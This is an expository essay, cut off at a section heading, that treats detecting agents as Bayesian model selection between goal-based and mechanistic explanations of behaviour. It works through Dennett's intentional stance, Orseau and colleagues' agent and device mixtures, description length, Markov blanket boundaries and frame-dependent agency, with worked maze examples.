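# Detecting the presence of other agents as a model-selection problem

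## What it means to infer that an agent is present

Agent detection is the problem of deciding from something's behaviour whether to explain it as an agent pursuing a goal or as a mechanism reacting to its surroundings. One way to make the problem exact is to write each explanation as a statistical model of the same behaviour, then choose the model that predicts it better after a penalty for complexity. Statisticians call this model selection.

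*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) simulates a yellow triangle that can step in four directions through a simple grid maze containing four stationary coloured balloons. Suppose the triangle goes down a corridor, turns at the end and reaches the magenta balloon. One observer thinks it was taking the shortest path to the balloon. Another thinks it goes straight until it meets a wall and then turns right, and that the balloon happened to be in its path. Both explanations fit everything observed so far. The observers may even agree about how the triangle works inside, since any physical system can be described in both ways. But over another twenty steps, the two explanations will probably start to predict different movements.

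### Dennett's three stances

Orseau and colleagues set out to formalise the philosophical version of this choice, which comes from Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he described three strategies for predicting what a system will do, which he called stances.

To predict a system's behaviour from the physical stance, you find out what it consists of and what is acting on it, and apply the laws of physics. A chemist works this way, and so does a cook who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, you skip the physics and assume that the system will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This shortcut only works for designed behaviour, so you would need physics again to predict what the clock would do if it were pumped full of liquid helium.

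The intentional stance is a further shortcut. You treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This works fairly well in chess. A typical position allows many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so someone who knows nothing about the opponent's brain or circuits can still rule out most moves.

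The trouble is that the strategy works, a little, on nearly everything. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path, and this was a good guide to protecting a water pump. Dennett also tries the stance on the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. If a successful prediction like this is enough, anything is an agent. Dennett replies that the stance adds no predictive power here, because anyone could have said beforehand that the lectern would stay where it was, and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

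That reply makes agency seem to depend on how much the observer knows. Dennett addresses this worry with an example he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict every human movement from particle physics without referring to beliefs. Dennett thinks people would still be agents, and not only in the eyes of less capable observers. In his example, an Earthling overhears one end of a phone call and learns that somebody is coming home early with the boss and will pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating every near-collision on the road. And a Martian who fails to see that countless different finger movements would all have placed the same order for 500 shares has missed a real regularity,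 an argument Dennett later developed in "Real Patterns". An observer is therefore free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well the stance predicts is an objective matter, which a statistician can work with.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, says that talk of wants and beliefs should unify episodes that a mechanical account treats separately, which is a more specific requirement than predictive success. For example, an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. The explanation "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" covers them all.

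Orseau and colleagues compare how much detail an explanation from each stance needs in three cases from Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), including a falling stone and a thermostat. The stone follows a parabola. Saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves that particular curve unexplained, and Newton's laws explain it more briefly than an account that adds the missing detail. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Bennett's condition gives little support for the intentional description, since an ordinary thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time and the mechanical account is already unified. Dennett calls the thermostat a degenerate case. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train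 if it were wired to other inputs and outputs, so its "belief" about the temperature is a thin sort of belief.

For the game-playing program, Orseau and colleagues use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program. The network maps a board position to a move, and it plays at a high level even without the full program's search through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of an enormous list of arbitrary-looking weights, and would be much longer than the description "It wants to win at go."

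This last comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the agent account. The short sentence leaves out the rules of go, and it predicts moves only for an observer who can work out which moves tend to win. Still, the network is the clearest of the three cases for the intentional stance, even though it is purely reactive. Whether a thing merely reacts to its inputs therefore does not settle which description is better.

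### Agent models and device models

Orseau and colleagues define both descriptions in terms of inputs and outputs so that they can compare them by calculation. At each step the system receives an input (what the triangle has in front of it) and returns an output (the direction it moves). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each output, or action, in each situation, which may include everything that has happened so far.

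A device model states such a rule directly, for example "turn right if there is a wall ahead, otherwise carry on." An agent model derives the rule from a utility function and a description of the environment. The utility function represents a goal by scoring outcomes, say 1 for reaching the magenta balloon and 0 for everything else. The description of the environment specifies what each action leads to. Together they determine which action is best at each step. Real agents make mistakes, so the model also needs a rationality parameter, a number for how reliably the agent picks the best action. Orseau and colleagues use a simple version in which the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε.

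The agent model arrives indirectly at a policy, the same kind of mathematical object that the device model specifies directly, so the two can be compared on the same data. Calling a system an "agent" here therefore means that the indirect route gives the simpler account of its policy, and doesn't imply that the system plans or has experiences. The comparison leaves out Dennett's design stance, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge. An account like "it is built to follow walls" would presumably count as a device model, because its predictions come from the rule rather than the purpose.

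### Scoring the two explanations

A smaller maze makes the arithmetic easy. An object comes to ten forks in a row, turns left or right at each and never goes back, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 exits. Four of them hold balloons: magenta, blue, red and green. The object comes out at the magenta balloon.

A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to what actually happened. The device can be modeled as a coin flip that picks left or right with probability ½ at each of the ten forks, which gives a likelihood of 1/1,024. The agent can be modeled as an object that heads for one particular balloon, turns correctly with probability 0.9 at each fork, and turns at random once it has gone wrong. If its goal is the magenta balloon, the likelihood is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

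But the observer wasn't told which balloon the object was after, and so needs a prior, a probability for each possibility before seeing the data. The obvious prior here is ¼ per balloon. The marginal likelihood is the average of the four likelihoods, weighted by the prior. Magenta contributes ¼ × 0.35 and the other balloons contribute almost nothing, so the total is about 0.087. Dividing this by 1/1,024 gives 89. This ratio of marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor.

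Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, trace the method to the statistician Harold Jeffreys in 1935, and report that I. J. Good credited Alan Turing with reaching it independently. The posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds. An observer who started at even odds should now put the odds of a balloon-seeker at 89 to 1. From the same evidence, an observer who thought beforehand that coin-like devices were a hundred times as common as balloon-seekers should put the odds slightly below even.

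Long paths have tiny probabilities, so it is easier to work with logarithms. The surprisal of an event with probability p is −log p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A turn to which the model gave probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11 nats, one at ½ has 0.69, and one at 0.01 has 4.61. Suppose one model gives some behaviour a probability of 0.02 and another gives it 0.001. The surprisals are 3.91 and 6.91 nats, a difference of 3 nats in favour of the first model. Since e³ is about 20, the odds are about 20 to 1, which matches 0.02 divided by 0.001.

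A negative log probability is also the length of a message. Telling somebody which of 1,024 equally likely exits the object used takes ten yes-or-no answers, and −log₂(1/1,024) is 10 bits. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) generalises this to any probabilistic hypothesis H. There is a code that describes the data D in −log P(D|H), with short codewords for what H makes likely. Any regularity in the data lets you shorten their description, so the best hypothesis is the one that compresses them most. The message must also state the hypothesis, so its total length, in bits or nats, is the two-part description length L(H) + L(D|H). For the maze, naming one of four balloons takes ln 4 = 1.39 nats, and describing the turns given that goal takes another 1.05. The total is 2.44 nats, compared with 6.93 for the coin.

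There is a third way to keep score, which is to predict each turn before it happens and add up the costs. By the chain rule of probability,

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Taking −log turns the product into a sum, so the total prediction loss is exactly the code length of the whole path. In the maze example, magenta and blue are to the left of the first fork, red and green are to the right, and the paths to magenta and blue separate at the second fork. An observer who considers the four goals equally likely gives left and right equal probability at the first fork. The loss is 0.69 nats on each of the first two turns, the same as for the coin. By the third fork, magenta has become the likely goal, and the loss on that turn is 0.19 nats. On the tenth turn it is 0.11. The losses on the ten turns add up to 2.44 nats, which is −ln of the marginal likelihood.

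Suppose a chess player has 36 legal moves each turn and always chooses one of six sensible ones. An observer who takes the intentional stance and spreads probability evenly over those six has a log loss of 1.79 nats per move, while one who knows only the rules has a log loss of 3.58. The first observer can seldom tell which move the player will make, but over twenty moves the difference is still about 36 nats, which is overwhelming evidence for the intentional stance.

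### Where the criteria part

So the Bayesian, the compressor and the forecaster agree, provided that they use the same models and the same priors. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) points out that choosing the shortest description is formally the same as choosing by Bayes factor whenever the code lengths come from marginal likelihoods. It also lists other legitimate codes, including the two-part code. A two-part code can never give a shorter description than the marginal likelihood built on the same prior, because it uses only the best member of the class and ignores the probability contributed by the rest. When one goal stands out, as magenta does here, the difference is negligible.

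The real disagreement starts when an observer picks the best-fitting goal without applying a penalty for the choice. If any of the 1,024 exits, with or without a balloon, can be the goal, every path will fit at least one goal.

| Cost of the same ten turns, in nats (lower is better) | Best-fitting member, choice free | Two-part description | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
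| Agent, four possible goals | 1.05 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Agent, 1,024 possible goals | 1.05 | 7.99 | 6.93 |

If we score the models only by best fit, the agent with 1,024 possible goals beats the coin by odds of 357 to 1, and it would do so on every path it could follow without a slip. If we average over the agent's goals instead, the two models tie exactly, because the agent model makes every path equally likely before the goal is known. Grünwald and Roos give the general reason. Enlarging a class of models can only improve its best fit, and a large enough class can fit any data perfectly. But when a single probability distribution represents the whole class, its probabilities must add up to 1, so fitting some data well means fitting other data worse.

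Device models also need a penalty for learned parameters. If the coin has an unknown bias, the observer has to learn it from the turns. For well-behaved models, this adds roughly ½ ln n nats of log loss per adjustable number after n observations, plus a constant. The ½ ln n term is 2.3 nats after a hundred turns. If the observer predicts each turn from the best fit so far, the loss can be infinite. After three left turns out of three, the best-fitting bias is "always left", which gives the first right turn probability zero. Grünwald and Roos recommend a slightly smoothed estimate, such as adding half a turn to each side, under which that right turn has probability ⅛ and a log loss of 2.08 nats.

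None of this determines which goals the observer should list. For the same path, the evidence for an agent was 89 to 1 when the list contained four balloons, but there was none when it contained all 1,024 exits at equal weight. Grünwald treats this dependence as a serious problem for the two-part code, since any hypothesis can have a short description in one code and a very long one in another. The choice of programming language matters less as the data get longer, because translating between two general-purpose languages adds only a fixed length to the description, but ten turns are too few to rely on this. The verdict therefore depends on the observer's prior list of plausible goals, though the score, given that list, is a fact about the path. This seems to be about as much objectivity as Dennett was claiming.

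### Whether there is an agent, and which goal it has

Inferring a system's goal does not establish that the system is an agent. Inverse reinforcement learning is an established set of methods for inferring goals from actions, but as Orseau and colleagues observe, these methods do not tell you whether to treat the system as an agent. They assume that it is one and divide the probability among its possible goals, so the probabilities add up to 1 even if the system is not an agent.

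Suppose the object follows the magenta route for four forks, leaves it at the fifth and wanders out of an empty exit. If it was after one of the four balloons, the probability that it was after the magenta one is 73 per cent. But the path is 1.4 times as likely under the coin model as under the agent class as a whole, so the question of which balloon it was after should probably not have come up.

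Conversely, an observer can be nearly sure that an object is seeking something without knowing what. Suppose we move the blue balloon so that the routes to its exit and the magenta balloon's exit split only at the tenth fork, and the object stops after nine correct turns. The evidence then favors a balloon-seeker over a coin by about 99 to 1, but the odds between magenta and blue are exactly even. This happens because the marginal likelihood adds up the support from both goals.

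Orseau and colleagues found a similar case on their grid, with an object that changed its target partway. From step 3 to step 19, the object seemed to be heading for one of the balloons other than the magenta one, but their calculation could not yet identify which. Over the whole path, the agent account, in a form that allowed for changes of goal, was still 34 nats ahead of the device account.

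## Choosing the candidate system and its variables

In the maze examples, the observer already knew that the triangle was the system to explain, that its input was whatever lay in front of it and that its output was its steps. Most formal tests for agency also take the system, its input and its output as given. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test of whether a machine's internal states can consistently stand for beliefs that guide optimal action. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only part of the relevant state.) They acknowledge that a general answer may first need a way to pick out a candidate system from a universe with nothing outside it, but they assume a machine with given inputs, internal states and outputs.

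Whether we detect an agent can depend on which system we choose as the candidate. Suppose the candidate is a house's boiler and its input is the signal from the thermostat. "Burn when the circuit is closed" predicts everything the boiler does, so adding a goal doesn't improve the prediction. If we include the thermostat, we have Dennett's borderline case. If we also include a resident who turns the dial up whenever it snows, "keep the people in this house warm" may be the shortest available account of the system's behavior.

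*A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, excluding the two that leave one side empty. Ten variables allow 1,022 divisions, and thirty allow more than a billion. An observer who tries them all will find some that look like agents by chance, and so needs stronger evidence for any one of them.

### Boundaries that screen off the inside

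One way to narrow the field is to look for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside of something from the outside. If z stands for the inside, s for the outside and b for the blanket, the condition is

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b).

Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the inside gives you no more information about the outside. In a causal network, the blanket of a set of variables consists of their direct causes, their direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

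A blanket is useful here because it has inputs and outputs. Suppose some of its variables act on the inside (the senses) and the others act on the outside (the actions). Beck and Ramstead (2025) point out in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that the blanket's statistics over time then give the probability of each action after any run of inputs. These probabilities make up a policy, and agent models and device models are rival explanations of that policy. But the mathematics is symmetric, and the same statistics also give the environment's "policy" towards the system, so the boundary alone doesn't determine which side to test.

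Requiring a blanket also rules out little, since every element has one at every moment. Earlier researchers in this tradition therefore required a blanket to stay attached to the same matter. Beck and Ramstead think this requirement is both too strict and too loose. It excludes a flame travelling down a fuse, because the burning material keeps changing, and it admits any stretch of the fuse, burning or not.

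Beck and Ramstead's algorithm lets the boundary move by labelling every observed element as object, boundary or environment at each moment. It fits a few hidden variables to each label. The object and environment variables can affect each other only through the boundary variables, and no element can change from object to environment without first being labelled boundary. Beck and Ramstead run the algorithm at least ten times and keep the run with the highest value of a computable lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. Choosing the boundary is therefore an earlier model-selection step, in which the best boundary is the one that gives the simplest adequate account of how the whole system moves.

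Beck and Ramstead tried their algorithm on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a row of hanging balls (five here) passes momentum from end to end. An older method, which looks for a fixed blanket in the forces between the balls, found a single object centred on the middle ball however the balls were moving. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging ball as the object, whichever side it was on, and the still balls as the environment, so the boundary existed only at the instant of a collision. Its second most common result labelled the still balls as the boundary between one thing on the left and another on the right. Beck and Ramstead note that people see the toy in both ways. Someone looking for agents would get a single candidate that crosses the cradle from the first result, and two candidates that never touch from the second.

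In another simulation, particles gathered into something like a cell. The algorithm allowed for up to eleven objects and found five: a disordered soup, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. An observer who wanted to test the cell as a single system that persists throughout would have to combine these objects.

The procedure doesn't test for goals, so it can pick out a flame as easily as an animal. Beck and Ramstead also warn against using the fitted model for prediction, because it treats nonlinear behaviour as noise and, without new data, its labels soon approach equal probability. An observer can use the model to find a candidate system but needs other models to test that candidate.

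### Systems that predict their own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, want a procedure that visitors to an exoplanet could use without knowing what its life forms look like. They look for collections of variables that carry information about themselves from the past into the future. Their tool is mutual information, I(X; Y), the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Write S and E for the present states of the system and the environment, and S′ for the system's next state. They define three measures:

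- Organismal individuality, A* = I(S′; S), is how well the system's present state predicts its next one.
- Colonial individuality, A = I(S′; S | E), is how much the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- Environmental determination, nC = I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

The measures give different results even when the system and the environment have one bit each. The values below are in bits, assuming that both bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

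| Rule for the system's next bit | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present bit, in an environment that changes at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy an environment that changes at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy an environment that never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip whenever the environment's bit is 1, in an environment that changes at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the unchanging environment, the system's bit and the environment's bit predict the next state equally well. A* counts all of this predictive information as the system's, while A counts none of it. With the flipping rule, you need both bits to predict anything, so A* detects no individual and A is as high as a single bit allows. Krakauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in a noisier two-variable model. They treat the measures as filters for different kinds of individual, namely organisms that have absorbed much information about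 their surroundings and looser collections, such as microbial ones, that regulate themselves through constant exchange.

A* and A have a serious defect as ways of finding boundaries, because neither can fall when you move a variable from the environment into the system. By the chain rule, the larger system's A* is the old A* plus two more mutual informations, which are never negative. An observer who maximises the score will therefore choose the whole universe as the individual. Krakauer and colleagues accept that precise boundaries would need a penalty on size, but they don't specify one. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025), which applies the idea to groups of species, requires an individual to predict its own future better than any of its parts, and requires every addition to make the prediction worse. No addition can lower the raw A*,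 so the rule only works with a score that penalises size in some way.

The right candidate system can also change over time. *Community First Theory* (2026) reports similar measurements on small communities of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Early on, 97 per cent of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. In the middle phase, when there were eight cells, 27 per cent of cells had states that effectively determined their own futures. Some of the coupling returned before the next division.

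### Looking for goals in every set of cells

The boundary methods start by locating a system and leave its goals for later, whereas Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts with the goals. The paper uses a cellular automaton, a world of cells that all change state together by a fixed rule, with no agents marked on it. Preference utilitarianism requires us to satisfy preferences, so Oesterheld needs a way to determine which parts of such a world have preferences.

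A "structure" is any finite set of cells together with their states at some time step. The probability that it has the utility function u comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure).

A utility function doesn't literally produce a structure, so Oesterheld interprets the likelihood P(structure | u) as the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put this structure there. The prior P(u) favours utility functions with short descriptions.

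Twenty cells, each on or off, allow 1,048,576 structures. An indifferent chooser picks each with equal probability. Suppose 1,024 of the structures serve some goal equally well and the rest serve it badly. A perfect chooser with that goal picks each of the 1,024 with probability 1/1,024. Finding one of them therefore favours the goal over indifference by a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits, so the goal is the better explanation only if its description is less than 10 bits longer. For the same reason, increasing entropy seldom counts as a preference. Almost any structure serves that goal, so a chooser pursuing it picks each one with about the same probability as an indifferent chooser.

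Oesterheld applies the formula to every finite set of cells at every time step, without selecting candidates first. For meaningless sets, Oesterheld relies on the formula to assign most of the probability to constant utility functions, which value all histories equally and so make no difference to any decision. These constant functions serve roughly the same purpose as a device model, because without them the probabilities of the possible goals would add up to 1 even for a random scatter of cells.

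This gives an enormous number of candidates, since a patch of 100 cells has about 10³⁰ subsets. A structure with a plausible goal will also overlap many others that fit that goal about equally well, such as the same structure minus one cell, and the formula counts each separately. Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. Whether they do is hard to check, because the formula is incomputable in theory as well as in practice.

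### One machine at two grains

People who agree on which region to look at can still describe it in different variables. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives an example from the Game of Life, John Conway's cellular automaton. Each cell has eight neighbours. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next step; if exactly two are on, it stays as it is; otherwise it will be off. Some patterns of cells travel across the grid, including a five-cell one called a glider, which changes shape as it moves and returns to its original shape every four steps. In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer out of such patterns, on a grid of around 10¹³ cells, and program it to play chess against itself.

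Which model best predicts the same grid depends on the variables we choose. If the variables are the cells, the device model uses the rule above to predict every cell's next state with certainty, so its log loss is zero and no goal can improve on it. If the variables are chess positions and moves, the rule for cells doesn't apply to them directly, and the intentional stance does very well. In the earlier chess example, the log loss was 1.79 nats per move for someone who expects sensible moves and 3.58 for someone who knows only the rules, which gives the intentional stance an advantage of about 72 nats over forty moves.

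Description length counts bits but not computing time, so using it alone to score models creates a problem. An observer who knew the state of every cell could run the rule forward for a few hundred thousand steps and read off the next move without error, and for that observer the cell rule scores better at both grains. The agent model is better for someone who sees the board but not the cells, or who must also account for computing time. Dennett is referring to the saving in computation when he calls it "stupendous".

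The coarse description needs a scheme that specifies which streams of gliders count as which chess moves. Dennett fixes this scheme before he predicts. An observer who chose it afterwards could interpret any sufficiently busy grid as a brilliant game, so a fair comparison has to include the scheme in the agent model's length.

### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that cases like this are the norm. Under the definition they adopt, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that applying each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

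To illustrate the choice of boundary, they borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the world. Similarly, if a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, we can count the whole network as part of the agent, or only the last few layers and treat the rest as part of the environment. The agent's optimal policy can depend on which boundary we choose.

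Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer chooses. Abel and colleagues cite a causal method for discovering agents, and its inventors say that its results depend on this choice. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour, also depends on the variables chosen.

Goals are too easy to find without some further principle. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°". A fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

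Abel and colleagues conclude that agency, which requires all of these conditions, is also relative to the frame. They offer this as a philosophical argument and concede that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof. The conclusion doesn't follow for every system. If something is the source of its actions only in frames where it fails to adapt, it is a non-agent in every frame, even though whether it meets each condition depends on the frame. Their description of the choices as "arbitrary" also seems too strong, because some admissible frames may be better than others. They themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a way to choose among them.

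Scientists already make such choices, usually by training. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, compares how different fields model the slime mould *Physarum*, a single cell that finds short routes through mazes to food. Control theorists, in Hallgren's account, treat each tube of the mould as a feedback loop:

dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the density of protoplasm in tube i, ρᵢ* is the level to which it tends to return, and the sum runs over neighbouring tubes. Cognitive scientists would mostly deny that the mould is an agent, because it has no working memory or representation of a goal, and they would expect it to carry nothing over from one maze to the next. Developmental biologists see regions of the cell as competent sub-agents whose local goals combine into a goal for the whole. Computer scientists see a distributed algorithm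 with a running time that they can estimate.

Hallgren regards these as different ways of compressing the same behaviour, each suited to what its field needs to predict, and says that different ones succeed in different contexts. They also differ in their candidate system, which is a tube for the control theorist and the whole organism for the cognitive scientist, and in how ready they are to be tested. The control equation yields predictions once someone supplies the numbers, although much of the information behind those predictions may be in the levels ρᵢ*, which also take bits to state. The biologists' formula, as Hallgren gives it, makes the system's goal an unspecified function of the local goals and their coordination, so it assigns no probability to anything the mould might do.

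### Whether the pattern is in the system

On Dennett's view, a result can be about the system even if the observer chooses the boundary, the variables and the grain. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data point by point, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His example is a printed pattern of five black bars, made of 900 black or white dots, with some of the dots wrong. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong at random, describing the errors takes about 730 bits, and adding a short description of the bars still keeps the total under 900. If half are wrong, the errors alone take 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing. The pattern would still be there if the same dots were rewritten as a string of hexadecimal digits, even though the string would look like noise to us.

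Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take the opposite view, arguing that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively and that existing measures only show how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Another reason is that the usual models put a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. When two mice are after the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

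The objection about detail counts more against knowing which goal a system has than against knowing whether it has one. In an earlier example, the magenta and blue balloons were exactly tied, yet the evidence still favoured some balloon-seeker by 99 to 1. A Bayes factor does measure fit, but the fit can be bad. If the observer fixes the frame beforehand, a mouse's random wandering will not favour a cheese-seeking model, however much the observer wants to find a cheese-seeker.

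The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools in suitable settings, with the modelling assumptions made explicit, and do not consider the measures fundamentally misguided. Dennett concedes that two observers can find different real patterns in the same data, and that the choice between the patterns is then up to the observer. In his example, Jones bets on a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, Brown bets on a complicated one and makes few, and both get rich.

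With enough data, a score would often separate Jones's pattern from Brown's. Suppose Jones is wrong a quarter of the time and Brown 5 per cent of the time, on yes-or-no predictions. Encoding the errors then takes 0.81 bits per prediction for Jones and 0.29 for Brown. If Brown's pattern takes 200 bits more to state, Brown has the better score after about 380 predictions, unless the effort of calculating them also counts. Dennett gives a harder case, in which two interpreters understand a woman called Ella differently. One predicts that she will kill herself and the other doesn't, yet over the long run their predictions are equally reliable and their accounts equally compact. Dennett holds that even her suicide wouldn't show which interpreter had been right about her beliefs, since each has had comparable failures and put them down to noise. A model comparison would also leave them tied, or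 nearly so, although it would easily rank either of them above someone who predicted Ella's behaviour from her horoscope.

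## Comparing an agent model with a device model by Bayes' rule

Once the observer has chosen a system, its inputs and its outputs, they can score the agent and device models. The ten-fork maze example used one model of each kind, with hand-picked numbers, but an observer seldom knows such numbers beforehand. Orseau and colleagues therefore average over many devices and over many agents, and apply Bayes' rule to the two averages, which they call mixtures.

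Let M_d be the probability that the device mixture gives to the system's outputs, given its inputs, and let M_g be the probability that the agent mixture gives to the same outputs. Both are marginal likelihoods. Each mixture starts with a prior probability of ½, so the posterior probability of an agent is

P(agent | inputs, outputs) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The ratio M_g / M_d is the Bayes factor. The formula for the posterior assumes that every path comes from one mixture or the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1 even if neither mixture describes the object well.

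### Devices as lookup tables

In principle, the device mixture can contain any models that predict outputs from inputs, even every computable device, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. For the balloon grid, Orseau and colleagues use a much smaller set of devices, whose only inputs are the direction of the last move and the contents of the next cell in that direction. The cell can be a wall, an empty space or a balloon in one of four colours. These six possibilities and the four possible last moves make 24 contexts, and each device is a lookup table that gives one of four moves for each context. There are 4²⁴ such tables, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. One of them keeps the object going straight until it meets a wall and then turns it.

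The observer doesn't know the table, and the device may not follow it perfectly. So in each context the four moves have unknown probabilities θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄, which add up to 1. If a context has come up T times and the object chose move i on Tᵢ of them, the likelihood for that context is θ₁ to the power T₁, times θ₂ to the power T₂, and so on. Averaging this over all possible values of the four probabilities, with equal weight on each, gives

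3! × T₁! × T₂! × T₃! × T₄! / (T + 3)!

M_d is the product of this expression over all the contexts. If there are A possible moves instead of four, each 3 becomes A − 1. A context that never comes up contributes a factor of 1, so unused rows of the table don't change M_d.

The formula gives the same number as predicting one move at a time, with move i given a probability of (Tᵢ + 1) / (T + 4), as though the object had already made each of the four moves once. If the object always makes the same move in some context, the successive probabilities of that move are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. The device model starts with equal probabilities for the four moves in every context, and its predictions improve quickly if the object is consistent.

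### Agents as goals with a slip rate

The agent mixture has four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, a standard planning calculation gives the value of every move from every cell. Later rewards count for less, so the best moves follow a shortest route.

Suppose that, for a particular goal, the object makes a best move on m of its T steps and some other move on the remaining n. If there is one best move at each step, it has probability 1 − ε and the three others share ε equally. The likelihood is then (1 − ε)ᵐ × (ε/3)ⁿ. The observer doesn't know ε either, so we average over all its values from 0 to 1. The integral is a standard one:

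∫₀¹ (1 − ε)ᵐ εⁿ dε = m! n! / (T + 1)! = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, m)],

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of the T steps were the good ones. Dividing by 3ⁿ gives the likelihood of the path under that goal. If two moves are equally good at some step, each of them gets half of 1 − ε, and the two bad moves get half of ε each, so that step contributes a factor of ½. M_g is the average of the results for the four goals.

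The closed form depends on a small change to the usual definition of ε. Under the usual definition, an agent that slips picks at random from all moves, including the best one, which makes the integral less simple.

Ten flawless steps have a likelihood of 1/11 under the right goal. One slip reduces this to 1/(11 × 10 × 3) = 1/330, a drop of 3.4 nats in log-likelihood. For an object that makes six good moves out of ten, the agent model's negative log-likelihood is 13.5 nats, including the factor of ¼ for the choice of goal. This is barely better than the 13.9 nats from giving every move a probability of ¼. At five good moves out of ten, the agent model does worse than this uniform guessing.

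### Ten steps by hand

Suppose an object is already moving up the grid and takes ten more steps, each the only best move towards the magenta balloon, which is still some way ahead. The magenta goal contributes ¼ × 1/11 = 1/44 to the agent mixture. The other balloons contribute almost nothing as long as they lie in other directions. The negative log probability of the ten steps under the agent model is therefore about ln 44, or 3.78 nats, whatever the shape of the path.

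Under the device model, the path's probability does depend on its shape. If the path is straight, all ten moves happen in one context, with an empty cell ahead and "up" as the last move. The formula gives a probability of 3! × 10!/13! = 6/1,716 = 1/286, or a negative log probability of 5.66 nats. The odds are 286/44, or 6.5 to 1 for an agent.

If the corridor has a bend, the object goes up five times, meets a wall, and goes right five times. The first five moves happen in the same context as before and have a probability of 3! × 5!/8! = 1/56. The turn happens in a new context, with a wall ahead, and has a probability of 1/4. The last four moves happen in a third context, with an empty cell ahead and "right" as the last move, and have a probability of 3! × 4!/7! = 1/35. The product is 1/7,840, or 8.97 nats. The odds for an agent rise to 7,840/44, or about 178 to 1.

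The bend matters because the device model learns a separate row of its table for each context. By the fifth move up, it gives "up" a probability of 5/8, but at the wall and again in the corridor beyond, it starts over at 1/4. The agent model with the magenta goal predicts the turn and the new direction without further learning. If the tenth step had landed on the balloon, it would have needed a fourth context, with a balloon ahead, and the odds would have been 407 to 1.

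Each time the same bend is repeated, it adds less evidence for an agent. The second time the object meets a wall while moving up, the device model gives the same turn a probability of 2/5, and the third time 1/2. A path is therefore strong evidence for an agent only if it keeps including moves that the goal predicts in situations the device hasn't yet met.

### How far the odds depend on the device model

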